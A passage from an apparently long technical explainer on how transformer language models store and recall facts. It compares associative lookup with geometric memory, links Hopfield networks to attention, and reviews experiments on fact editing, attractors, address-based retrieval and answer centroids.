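In the same paper, Garcia and colleagues prove a theorem that any feed-forward layer, whatever it does, can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory. The rewriting uses a sufficiently varied set of inputs as cues and the layer's own outputs as contents, and adjusts the measure of overlap. Calling a feed-forward layer an associative memory is therefore not yet a finding about facts. It would become one if the entity vectors turned out to be arbitrary labels and the layer's weights depended on the particular facts.

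### A memory made of positions

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe a memory without a separate table of associations. If Φ(u) is the vector of entity u, the two kinds of memory score a possible continuation v as follows:

- associative: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)
- geometric: Φ(u) · Φ(v)

In the associative formula, W contains the facts and the vectors are arbitrary. The geometric formula has no W, and the positions of the vectors alone determine the score. Suppose training contains only the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D. An associative memory gives A–C and A–D the same score, about zero, because neither pair was in training. In a geometric memory, A lies closer to C than to D.

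Noroozizadeh and colleagues built a graph to test which kind of memory a network develops. In the graph, many separate paths of equal length run outwards from a central node, and every node is a meaningless token. The model learns the graph one edge at a time, by naming a neighbour of a given node. For some paths, it is also trained to name the full path from the centre when given the outermost node. The test uses paths whose edges appeared in training only separately.

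The first node after the centre is the difficult one to predict, because each later node just follows the one before it. The researchers therefore trained some models on only the edges and the first nodes of 75% of the paths. For the remaining paths, these models predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. This worked for a transformer and for Mamba, a type of network without attention.

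An associative memory should fail here. It would have to look up the outermost node's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on for up to ten lookups before producing any output. Training doesn't reward the correct steps in between. A chain with a single wrong lookup ends at the wrong node and has the same loss as a chain of random lookups, so the loss doesn't guide training towards the right combination. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the effort of finding it to grow exponentially with path length.

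They present this as an intuition, since the existing proofs concern other tasks, but two observations support it. Models with frozen random vectors, which must rely on lookup, failed at the task. Models given the graph in the prompt, which therefore could not learn positions for its nodes, failed even on small graphs.

Learned positions reduce the whole chain to one step. If all nodes of a path lie close together, the model only has to pick the centre's neighbour closest to the outermost node it was given. In the trained vectors, the outermost node of each path was closer to the first node of its own path than to those of the others. The same pattern appeared when the model had learned only edges, so practice in finding paths did not create the geometry. Further training on first nodes then gave high accuracy on unseen paths.

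Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this navigation, although nothing travels along the path. The model compares positions once.

### What Node2Vec explains and what remains open

Training showed the model only neighbouring nodes, so the information about distant ones needs an explanation. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for one in a much simpler network, modelled on Node2Vec, a method for placing the nodes of a graph in space. The network has one vector per node, scores a pair of nodes by the dot product of their vectors, and has no intermediate layer that could serve as a lookup table.

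The explanation starts from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Multiplying ℓ copies of A together gives Aˡ, which counts the ℓ-step routes between any two nodes. An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values over the nodes that A only scales, by a factor called its eigenvalue. If two patterns have eigenvalues 2 and 1, the first outweighs the second by 2 to 1 in A but by 1,024 to 1 after ten steps. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore describe how the graph is connected over long distances, even though A records only neighbours.

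The Node2Vec model's vectors settled on a few of these dominant patterns and lost the rest. (Strictly, the remaining patterns matched the eigenvectors of a closely related matrix, the graph Laplacian.) This happened even though the vectors had more dimensions (100) than the small graphs had nodes, and nothing in the training penalised complicated solutions. The transformer's vectors formed similar but less orderly shapes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformer combines the geometry with some associative memory.

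It is still unexplained why the models learn the geometry rather than a lookup table. They had room for a lookup table, since Nichani and colleagues showed that a network with about 400 dimensions can hold some 160,000 associations, enough for the large graphs. A lookup table is also easier to find. On one tiny graph it formed within two steps of training, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry isn't much more compact either, because for graphs with few edges per node a lookup table needs at most twice the space. The Node2Vec model can't explain why the models learn the geometry, because the two kinds of memory never compete in it.

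It is unclear how far these results carry over to language. The models were small or mid-sized, started from random weights and learned only symbols. The facts in the graph also depend on one another, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for unconnected facts. Taken alone, the link between France and Paris is a single edge that isn't part of a longer path. If geometry plays a part in recalling a capital, it must have another source, and an obvious candidate is that France has many attributes at once.

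### France as a sum of its attributes

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, every attribute has a code, a short list of +1s and −1s, and a subject's vector contains the codes of all its attributes. The feed-forward layer only selects the code for the relation in question.

Take three relations, numbered 1 for capital, 2 for language and 3 for continent, and let the codes be Paris = (+1, −1), French = (+1, +1) and Europe = (−1, +1). The vector for France puts them side by side and leaves a last place for the number of the relation:

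France = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, 0)

The vector for "language" is zero everywhere except in the last place, where it has a 2. Attention adds the two vectors:

France + language = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, 2)

The feed-forward layer now calculates a gate for each of the three codes, equal to twice the difference between the code's number and the number in the last place. For a question about language, the gates are 2, 0 and 2. It then replaces every number x in a code with

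[x − gate]₊ − [−x − gate]₊

where [ ]₊ turns negative numbers into 0. With a gate of 0, the formula leaves +1 and −1 as they are. With a gate of 2, both brackets are negative and the result is 0. The codes for Paris and Europe disappear, and (+1, +1) remains, which is "French". With a 1 in the last place the same layer would have returned "Paris", and with a 3, "Europe".

None of the weights in this layer is specific to France. If the vector for Japan contains the codes for Tokyo, Japanese and Asia, the layer will answer questions about Japan without any change to its weights. An associative memory would need new entries in W for a new country.

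The codes can be short because the number of possible codes grows exponentially with their length. For N entities and R relations, the construction needs 6R log₂N + 1 dimensions. With 4,096 entities and three relations, that is 217 dimensions, and doubling the number of entities adds only 18. The feed-forward layer grows just as slowly. However, the table of input vectors has a row for every entity, and according to the paper, the total number of weights is similar to that of an associative memory. The construction stores the facts in this table, which the model reads at the start, rather than in the layers that compute. Unlike the proof of Nichani and colleagues, this proof also allows different relations to share answers.

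### Does training find this solution?

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 entities, with 2 to 16 relations. Models that could adjust their input vectors learned every fact with 128 dimensions. The construction would need 1,153 dimensions for 16 relations, so training evidently packs the codes more tightly. With frozen random input vectors, a model needed 512 dimensions to learn 16 relations.

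The difference widens with the number of entities. Each time that number doubled, models with adjustable vectors needed a roughly constant number of extra dimensions, while models with frozen vectors and a feed-forward layer of fixed width needed about twice as many dimensions as before, as one would expect of a lookup table.

Each trained vector was a sum of the codes along different directions, which the paper calls a *superposition*, whereas the France example keeps the codes in separate places. A separate linear map for each relation could still read the right attribute almost without error from the vectors of entities it had not been fitted on. With frozen vectors, the same method did no better than chance.

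To test whether the model used these codes, the researchers changed the code for one relation in a subject's representation. The model's answer changed to match, while its answers for the subject's other relations mostly stayed the same. They then replaced all the facts with new random ones and wrote the matching codes into the subject vectors, leaving the feed-forward layer as it was. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining, although a layer that had stored the old facts would have been useless for this. This is the best evidence that a trained layer can act as a general selector, because it tests the layer on facts it wasn't trained on.

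The two kinds of memory also fail differently when space is short. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, a model with adjustable vectors got 59% of the answers right. In 84% of its errors, it gave another attribute of the same subject, like answering "Paris" when asked for France's language. A frozen model of similar accuracy did this in 39% of its errors. If errors were random, the figure would be 0.37%.

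The paper likens such confusions to language models' hallucinations, such as naming the wrong country's capital. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because less than 3% of the errors were answers that belonged to a similar subject, as another country's capital would. The artificial facts also have no types, so the model can't learn from them that "Paris" can't be a language, while real models learn such restrictions easily.

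*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports the opposite arrangement in transformers that memorise random sequences of zeros and ones. Attention conveys which sequence the model is processing, and the feed-forward layers store memories specific to the training data. The difference may come from the task, since a sequence of zeros and ones has no input vector of its own and the layers have to store its content.

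Many real names also have no single row in the input table. "Angela Merkel", for example, spans several tokens. A language model has to assemble her attributes in the early layers before anything can select from them, and those layers may well do this by lookup. In that case, an associative memory might write the superposition of attributes and a selector might read it.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

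The capacity results, the graph experiments and the tests of the selector all come from small models trained from scratch on artificial data. There is less evidence for pretrained language models, and most of it is correlational.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* looks for superposed attributes in five language models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B, using 42 relations and 4,610 subjects (people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages). For each relation, a linear probe was trained to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the model's state at the subject. On subjects not used in training, the probes for Qwen3-14B ranked the correct token first in the entire vocabulary for 66% of facts about people and 46% of facts about films. The probes mostly worked best on layers in the second half of the network.

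This goes further than the linear relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, which predicted the model's final state. Here the state at the subject points directly towards the output vector of the answer. The result also held on T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The probes were right for 53% to 55% of facts in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

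However, a probe can pick up clues from the spelling of a name, and a baseline that always guesses the most common answer doesn't control for that. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes identified a person's language in 85% of cases but their place of birth in only 30%, as expected if names revealed part of the answer. Some of the signal was already in the input vectors, before any layer had processed them, but it grew considerably in later layers, so the names alone don't account for it. The researchers didn't repeat the code swap in the pretrained models, and they state that the causal evidence for their mechanism is limited to the artificial setting.

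They also trained a model that falls between the two, with one layer and about 7 million weights. It learned the same real facts from some 184,000 sentences. A linear map could read 71% of the answers from its input vectors but only 52% from its states after the layer. This fits the idea that a small model stores attributes in its input vectors if it can. In the large pretrained models, the attributes become most readable far above the input, so the layers must do much of the processing that makes them readable.

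### Changing one fact without disturbing others

An associative memory is easy to correct in principle. To change France's capital to Lyon, one adds (Lyon − Paris)Franceᵀ to W. The cue for France then returns Lyon instead of Paris, and a cue orthogonal to France returns what it did before. In the example where Japan overlaps with France by 0.6, the cue for Japan used to return Tokyo + 0.6 × Paris and now returns Tokyo + 0.6 × Lyon. The cross-talk is no larger, and Tokyo is still the top answer. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, follows the same principle with a correction for cues that usually occur together.

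Garcia and colleagues tested how cleanly this can work in a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote which books. They had stored the facts in a frozen feed-forward layer, which they could swap for one holding a revised set. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines success on the changed facts, no effect on the others, and transfer to new wordings. AlphaEdit, a method that adjusts the existing weights, scored 0.550, even though the facts were in a lookup memory.

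How to edit a fact in a geometric memory depends on which version is correct. If the vector for France is a superposition, one can replace the code for Paris with the code for Lyon without changing France's other attributes or the other countries. Swaps in trained models confirmed this. Editing the feed-forward layer would be a mistake, because every country uses the same selector. Correcting a fact is harder in a large language model, because the layers have to rebuild the state at "France" for each prompt.

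If the positions encode a whole graph, moving one entity changes its distance to all the others. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, tested this with 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. Each fact specified which entity lies one to four places from another, in either direction, in one of the rings. A two-layer transformer learned these facts, and its representations also formed rings. When the researchers changed a single fact with ROME, the rings became distorted or fell apart, and the model got worse at recalling other facts and drawing inferences from them.

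Even a perfect edit would cause some of this disturbance, because if an entity gets a new neighbour, the entity two places away should change too. The damage also grew with the distance along the ring between the old answer and the new one, which is more informative. In an associative memory with arbitrary vectors, all wrong answers are about equally far from the right one, so an entity two places away should be no easier to insert than one on the opposite side. We would expect the damage to depend on distance if the model stored its facts in the arrangement of the entities.

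Nishi and colleagues found similar damage in pretrained Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week, which form a ring in the models' representations too. But the order of the weekdays is unusually regular knowledge. The researchers also tested countries and their cities, which form a tree, but they describe that replication as preliminary.

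## Is settling into a region different from retrieving a memory?

An associative memory with a weight matrix W produces its answer, along with any cross-talk, in a single multiplication. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a memory that feeds each result back in as the next cue. Its units are either on or off, and each memory is a pattern over all of them. Part of a pattern is enough to recover the rest. Hopfield gives the example of a reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier, which a good memory should find from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from the misspelling "Vannier".

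Hopfield's network removes much of the cross-talk because each update sets a unit to either on or off. If a cue is 60% one stored input and 40% another, a single multiplication returns the two outputs in the same proportions, while Hopfield's network very probably ends up with the first output alone.

### A memory with four units

For example, a network of four units, each either on (1) or off (−1), can store the pattern x = (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between two units is the product of their values in x, and no unit connects to itself (so W is xxᵀ with its diagonal set to zero). The weight is therefore 1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 between all other pairs. Updating a unit means adding up the other units' values, each multiplied by its weight to that unit, and setting the unit to 1 if the sum is positive or −1 if it is negative.

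Every state s also has an energy, which *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) writes as

E = −½ sᵀWs

Each of the six pairs of units lowers the energy by 1 if the two units' values fit the weight between them and raises it by 1 if they don't. In the stored pattern all six pairs fit, so the energy is −6. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include this unit no longer fit, so the energy rises to 0. When the first unit updates, its sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it returns to 1, restoring the pattern and the energy of −6. The other three units already have the signs their sums require, so the result is the same whichever unit updates first.

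Hopfield showed that no update can raise the energy if the weights are symmetric. The network must therefore settle into a state that further updates don't change.

In this network, settling and retrieving are the same event. The sum for unit i equals

xᵢ(x · s) − sᵢ

The term x · s measures how well the current state matches the stored pattern, which is what a lookup does. The review *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* also describes these models as comparing a state with a list of memories and retrieving the closest. But x · s also determines how strongly the update pushes the state towards x, which is movement through a space.

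The same network can answer a question. Let units 1 and 2 stand for "France" and units 3 and 4 for "Paris". Hopfield suggests holding the known units fixed while the others adjust. With units 1 and 2 fixed at 1, the sum for unit 3 is −2 plus the value of unit 4, so it is negative whichever value unit 4 has. The same is true for unit 4, so "France" produces "Paris" whatever values units 3 and 4 start with. We could say that the network looked up Paris under France or that its state fell into the France–Paris basin. These descriptions differ only in wording, so no experiment could decide between them.

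Settling can also happen without retrieval. The reversed pattern (−1, −1, 1, 1) also has an energy of −6, because flipping every unit leaves all the products unchanged. It is as stable as x, although nobody stored it. Of the 16 possible states, five settle in x, five settle in its reverse, and the other six can settle in either, depending on which unit updates first.

Larger networks have further stable states that were never stored. Hopfield stored five random patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern, 5% ended very near one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". A stable region in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model learned a fact there.

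### The match with attention

Hopfield's network holds few memories, about 0.15 per unit before recall goes badly wrong. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version whose states can take any value, with the update

new state = X softmax(βXᵀ state)

The columns of X are the stored patterns, so Xᵀ state lists how much the state overlaps with each of them. Softmax turns the overlaps into positive weights that add up to 1, and a larger β puts more of the weight on the largest overlap. The new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update lowers an energy until the energy levels off, and that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

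"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" defines retrieval as settling. A pattern is stored only if all states within some sphere around it converge to a single point, and it is retrieved once the updates bring the state close to that point.

Suppose the network stores France = (1, 0) and Japan = (0.6, 0.8) and starts at France, so the overlaps are 1 and 0.6. With β = 10, the new state is about 98% France and 2% Japan, and further updates keep it near there. With β = 1, the first update gives 60% France and 40% Japan, and repeated updates move the state to (0.8, 0.4), halfway between the two. The network then has one region for both countries and no longer distinguishes them. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats it as a drawback that this update can settle on an approximation of a stored pattern or a blend of several, and develops alternatives that retrieve patterns exactly.

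An attention head does almost the same calculation. It compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each available position, applies softmax to the results to get weights, and uses these to average a set of value vectors. If the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is 1/√d, where d is the length of a key, the two calculations give identical weights. The outputs also match if the head uses its input vectors unchanged as queries, keys and values, but real heads transform them first. In the general version by Ramsauer and colleagues, the values are a function of the keys, whereas a transformer calculates them separately.

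The match means that a head can perform one update of a memory that would settle if the update were repeated. One update may be enough for the head to work as a complete memory. If a pattern overlaps with itself much more than with any other pattern, a single update from nearby lands very close to the point where repeated updates would settle, and the error shrinks exponentially as the difference between these overlaps grows.

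It proves much less about facts in the weights. The patterns in an attention head's memory come from the words of the prompt. For "The capital of France is", they are the keys for those five words, so the head can output "Paris" only if the weights have already contributed it, for example by adding it to the state at "France". Ramsauer and colleagues also describe a layer whose stored patterns are learned and fixed, which is closer to a feed-forward layer, but they propose it as a component and don't show that existing models work this way.

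The match also doesn't show that heads settle. A head's output consists of values, which need not resemble the keys, and the transformer adds this output to the state rather than replacing the state. Heads also don't necessarily pick out a single item. In their 2020 analysis of BERT, a language model from 2018, Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of a head's attention. Most heads averaged over several tokens, and many in the lower layers averaged over more than half the text, which is hard to call retrieving a memory.

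### Can a network with a fixed number of layers have attractors?

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, add two conditions to the basic idea of an attractor. The attractor must be the smallest set of states to which nearby states "eventually" flow, and the system must run on its own as they do, or at least without changing inputs that favour one candidate state over another. In a real system, they look for states that gather in a small part of the space, return there after a disturbance, and then stay there for a long time.

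The strongest objection to calling a transformer's regions attractors is that attractors are defined by where states eventually settle, and a single pass through the network has no equivalent of "eventually". Qwen2.5-3B, the model Liang and colleagues studied, applies 36 layers with different weights once each, then stops. Layer 21 may move a state far even if layer 20 would leave it unchanged. Attention also brings in new information from other positions at every layer, so the state at the last position does not evolve independently.

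States can even draw together without any attractor. For example, if a state is a single number, one layer might halve its distance to 0 and the next might halve its distance to 10. The states 0 and 8 would become 0 and 4, then 5 and 7. The gap would shrink from 8 to 2, but the states would not have settled anywhere, and another layer could send both to 100.

Liang, Fiete and colleagues nevertheless call the dynamical description exact. They argue that each layer turns a state h into h + Δ(h), and that the fixed points of the resulting system are what the model has memorised. But Δ is a different function in every layer, which the notation doesn't show. One can treat all 36 layers as a single map and look for its fixed points, but the network applies that map only once before it produces a token, so the state need not end up near a fixed point.

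They support their description with the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each number in a component's output responds to each number in its input. They split it into a symmetric part, which stretches or shrinks differences between states, and an antisymmetric part, which rotates them. The feed-forward layers had the largest symmetric part, by a factor of 25 in squared size. The part of attention that writes values was strongly symmetric in form, as in a Hopfield network. The measurements cover seven layers and five prompts. They don't establish that differences shrink, because a symmetric part has the same squared size whether it stretches differences or shrinks them by an equal amount.

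A more defensible reply gives up the fixed points and claims only that successive layers bring nearby states closer together, which researchers can measure by disturbing a state. Mathematicians have defined attractors for systems whose rules change, where the attracting set may move from one step to the next, but these definitions also assume unlimited time. A transformer could have at most a finite version, a path through the layers that nearby states move toward.

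The other reply is that the network does repeat itself when it writes, because it runs again with the same weights for every new token. This is true, but if "Paris" is a single token, the answer is complete before the second run begins. Liang and colleagues used five-digit codes, which take longer to state but still allow only five runs. The input also grows with each token, so the rule changes from run to run. Counting the whole text as part of the state makes the rule constant again, but then the text is what settles.

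In the preprint *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested whether texts settle in this way. Kaplanski fed OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, its own output for 30 steps, inserted foreign text along the way, and sorted the resulting texts into clusters. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens permanently moved it out of its cluster in about 36% of runs. When the loop kept all its text, the share of runs passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% by 1,500. The loop's stability therefore depended heavily on how much text it kept, which is set outside the model.

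Even without any insertion, random sampling led 35% of paired runs from the same prompt to end in different clusters, and Kaplanski describes the regimes only as "attractor-like". Repetition over tokens makes something like attractors possible in long texts, but it doesn't give a single fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, its own basin.

### What access by address looks like

In a Hopfield network, the state the network settles into is the content of the memory. In access by address, the state specifies only where to look, and the content comes from somewhere else. The preprint *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports access by address for facts stated in the prompt.

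A typical prompt contains a list such as "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about what one of the people eats. The model could find the right fact by the name or by its place in the list. Zhou took the state at the last token of the prompt and measured how it changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second. Averaged over many lists, this change is what Zhou calls the *ordinal vector*. According to the hypothesis,

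state = context + address + a small remainder

where the context part is the same for all questions about a list, and the address depends only on whether the fact came first, second, third and so on.

If this is correct, adding the ordinal vector to a question about the first fact in a new list should make the model give that list's second fact, whatever it is. Zhou tested this on lists of four facts with new names and foods, adding a vector once at a layer chosen beforehand. In a second experiment, Zhou took the entire state from a question about one list and used it to replace the state in a question about another. The table shows how often the model gave the fact the address specified.

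| Change to the state | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Change measured in the same list | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Whole state from another list | 80.9% | 72.0% | 51.3% |

The last row is the clearest sign that the state holds an address. A state taken from a question about the third fact in one list made the model name the third food in the other list. The model rarely gave the complete answer from the original list, so the state contained the position "third", not the food.

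Two controls separate a fact's position in the text from the name it contains. When Zhou reversed the order of two facts, switching between the same two people moved the state in nearly the opposite direction. The second control used texts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases in each model, the state was closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position.

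The address does not last to the end of the network. In Gemma, the content had begun to replace it by layer 23. In one experiment, adding the ordinal vector worked in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and never at layer 23. At layer 23, a transplanted state made the model begin with the first token of the answer from the old list in 67% of cases. One such answer was "baked apple crumble", which joined the first word from the old list to a food from the new one.

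The model apparently navigates to an address and then retrieves the prompt's content there. The question moves the model's state to the address, which is a position in a continuous space. In lists of up to eight facts, later addresses were closer together, and the ordinal vector reached an address more reliably the further that address was from its nearest neighbour, unlike slots in a computer's memory, which don't interfere with their neighbours.

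The results are weaker outside tidy lists. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the ordinal vector succeeded in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama. Zhou also notes that in long lists, models find facts partly by their words. A fact stored in the weights, such as the capital of France, has no place in a list when the prompt doesn't state it, so it would need a different kind of address, if it has one.

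### Tests that could separate the two

In a transformer, unlike a Hopfield network, lookup and settling could come apart, and three experiments could help to show whether they do.

Zhou's transplant could be adapted to facts in the weights. Because the weights are the same for every prompt, the experiment needs two versions of a model, the original and one edited to output "Lyon" as the capital of France. The experimenter gives both the same question and copies the state at the last position from the original into the edited version, one layer at a time. If the edited model still outputs "Lyon", the state at that layer only specified what to look up, but if it outputs "Paris", the state already contained the answer. An abrupt switch between two layers would favour lookup. A gradual change would fit movement better, although many small lookups could produce a similar pattern.

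A second test is to move the state at "France" towards the state at "Japan" in small steps and read the answer at each step. If the states are arbitrary labels, the answers should be "Paris" and "Tokyo", perhaps with some confusion at the border. If the arrangement of the countries carries information, the path might pass near a third country and yield its capital more often than paths in random directions do. A direct jump from "Paris" to "Tokyo" would not distinguish retrieval from navigation, because a Hopfield network jumps too.

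An experimenter could test for settling directly by disturbing a state, then running one of the middle layers two or three times before continuing. If that layer pulls states towards a resting place shared by "Paris" questions, each repetition should bring the state closer to it. A lookup that adds a fixed value whenever its cue matches would add it again each time and overshoot. A state that kept approaching the same place would therefore be hard to explain as a single lookup. Failure to approach it would be only weak evidence against settling, since models never run a layer twice in training.

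## Do questions with the same answer end in the same region?

Measuring convergence requires asking a model many questions that share an answer and comparing the states they produce. Capitals don't work for this because no two countries share one. Rana therefore used relations whose answers recur, such as citizenship.

### Finding the centre of an answer

The 2,256 facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and have only 62 different answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. A country can be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. A separate language model reworded the questions without access to the answers. For example, "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" also appeared as a casual message starting with "Hi".

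Rana put the questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, which answered between 48% and 67% of the plain questions correctly. Rana calculated the answer centroids for every layer from the states at the last position of the prompt.

Each centroid averages questions that Llama gave the same answer to, whether or not the answer was true. If Llama calls a Chilean an Argentinian, that question counts towards Argentina. The centroids come from questions about half of the people, towns and other subjects, and the test questions are about the other half, because several questions about one person are nearly copies of each other.

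A few numbers in each state are much larger than the rest and would dominate any distance measurement, so Rana kept the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescaled them to count equally. *Readability* is the share of test questions whose state is nearest to the centroid of the answer the model gave. The comparison includes only answers of the same kind, so random guessing among the 24 countries would succeed about 4% of the time.

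### A jump within one layer

In Llama-3.1-8B, readability jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. All four models had such a jump. Rana calls the layer where it happens the *onset layer*, and its depth ranged from 47% to 71% of the way through the network.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Onset layer | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
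| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the onset layer | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

Even before the jump, readability was well above what the spelling of the questions alone allows, but it did not increase as the jump approached. Rana suggests that the early signal may come from information the model already stores about the subject's name.

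Because the rescaling might have exaggerated the jump, Rana also measured *tightness* on the original states:

tightness = (average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre) / (average squared distance of the states from their own centroid)

Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold between its lowest and highest values. The steps into and out of the onset layer made up 16% to 32% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, compared with 5% to 13% if the rise had been even across layers. Tightness then rose more slowly for about ten layers. The answer becomes identifiable abruptly, but the states take much longer to gather. A state at the onset layer can be closer to Argentina's centroid than to any other country's and still be far from all of them.

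Sports are an exception. Their readability rose by only 7 to 19 percentage points at the onset, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. The reason is unclear. Sports are the only answers that aren't names, but there are also only ten of them, all from one relation.

### What the questions in a region have in common

Questions answered with "Argentina" may share more than their answer, since many ask about citizenship and many have the same wording. Rana therefore built centroids from questions about one relation and tested them on questions about the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids from questions about people identified the countries of towns and films almost as well as before. Averaged over all combinations, readability at 90% of the network's depth was 91%, compared with 94% for ordinary centroids. In the other models it ranged from 76% to 90%. Centroids built only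 from plain questions worked just as well on the rewordings.

The questions also share an output word, so the states might gather only because they all point towards the output vector of "Argentina". To test this, Rana removed the part of every state that lay along the output vectors of all 62 names, then rebuilt the centroids. Readability changed by no more than one percentage point in any model.

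The region is therefore more than the output direction of a word. It could still be a plan to say that word, because a plan formed in the middle of the network doesn't have to lie along the output vectors. Rana acknowledges that the experiments can't show whether it is.

Regions group questions by the answer the model gives, even when that answer is wrong. The region for "Argentina", for example, includes the questions that the model wrongly answers with "Argentina". Ordinary centroids identified the given answer in 86% to 94% of questions, while centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer in 61% to 75%. When two models disagreed about a question, each model's state was closer to its own answer than to the other's in 66% to 88% of cases, depending on the pair.

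### Moving a state to another answer

To test whether the models use the centroids, Rana took between 121 and 233 wrong answers per model and applied the centroid move, h′ = h + c(right) − c(given), at one layer. If h is c(given) plus some offset, h′ is c(right) plus the same offset, so the state doesn't land exactly on the right answer's centroid.

At 90% of the network's depth, the move corrected 97% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but gave the right answer in only 2% to 4%. The effect did not depend on whether the target answer was correct. Moves towards a third, randomly chosen answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases, and moves towards a chosen wrong answer changed 68% to 89% of right answers to that one.

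Before the onset, the moves corrected at most 1% of errors. Their small size may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. The centroids drift apart with depth, so an early move was only 3% to 5% as long as the state, while a move at 90% of the depth was 42% to 49% as long. But just before the onset, moves 5% to 8% as long as the state corrected at most 1% of errors, while moves of similar size at the first tested depth after it corrected 4% to 16%.

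Rana also enlarged the early moves in Llama-3.2-1B. At the onset layer, a 17% move corrected 36% of errors. At earlier layers, even a 44% move corrected at most 4% of errors, the same as a random move of that size. So early centroids lack something that later ones have, at least in the smallest of the four models.

The highest correction rates are the hardest to interpret. A move nearly half as long as the state, made with only a few layers left, may write the answer directly into the output. Rana removed the output directions when measuring readability but not when making the moves, which used the full difference between the centroids. Rana accepts this objection to the late moves and relies more on the contrast between results before and after the onset.

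### Near misses

Rana calls a wrong answer to an open question a *near miss* if the model chooses the right answer from four options in at least three of the four orders in which they are presented. For example, the model might answer "Chile" to the open question but choose "Argentina" from the options. Rana calls all other errors *gaps*. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of errors in the three larger models but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

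The two kinds of error already differ at the onset layer. When Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the state, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 in near misses and 4 to 8 in gaps. This rank separated near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random near miss above a random gap, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence in its reply did worse, at 0.49 to 0.66.

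The right answer's rank among the model's final output probabilities did about as well as the geometry, at 0.77 to 0.82, so the centroids reveal the runner-up earlier but no more accurately. Computing either rank also requires knowing the right answer, so neither can be used to detect unknown errors. The right cue could also have come second in a lookup.

### How a lookup could produce the same regions

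Suppose that the model looks up a person's country and attention heads then add a fixed vector, v(Argentina) or v(Chile), to the state at the last position. Every state that leads to "Argentina" then consists of v(Argentina) and a remainder that depends on the question. If the average remainder is about the same for all answers, it cancels out when we subtract one centroid from another:

c(Argentina) − c(Chile) ≈ v(Argentina) − v(Chile)

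Rana's move would then exchange one lookup result for another. The states would converge when the vector arrived, whatever the wording or relation, and false answers would converge as true ones would. Early moves would fail at any size because the centroids would not yet contain these vectors, so the differences between them would point in some other direction. Rana similarly suggests that early moves fail because the arriving answer overwrites whatever an experimenter added before, but has not tested this.

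Rana's results are therefore good evidence that questions with the same answer converge, but they don't show that the model navigates to the answer. They come from one independent researcher, who has published the code and data. They cover only short questions with a fixed set of answers, in models with at most about 9 billion weights.

The arrangement of the regions may be more informative. The lookup just described would work equally well wherever the vectors for Argentina and Chile lay. But if the regions form a continuous surface on which nearby positions have related meanings, a state's position carries information beyond a single answer.

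### Islands or a map?

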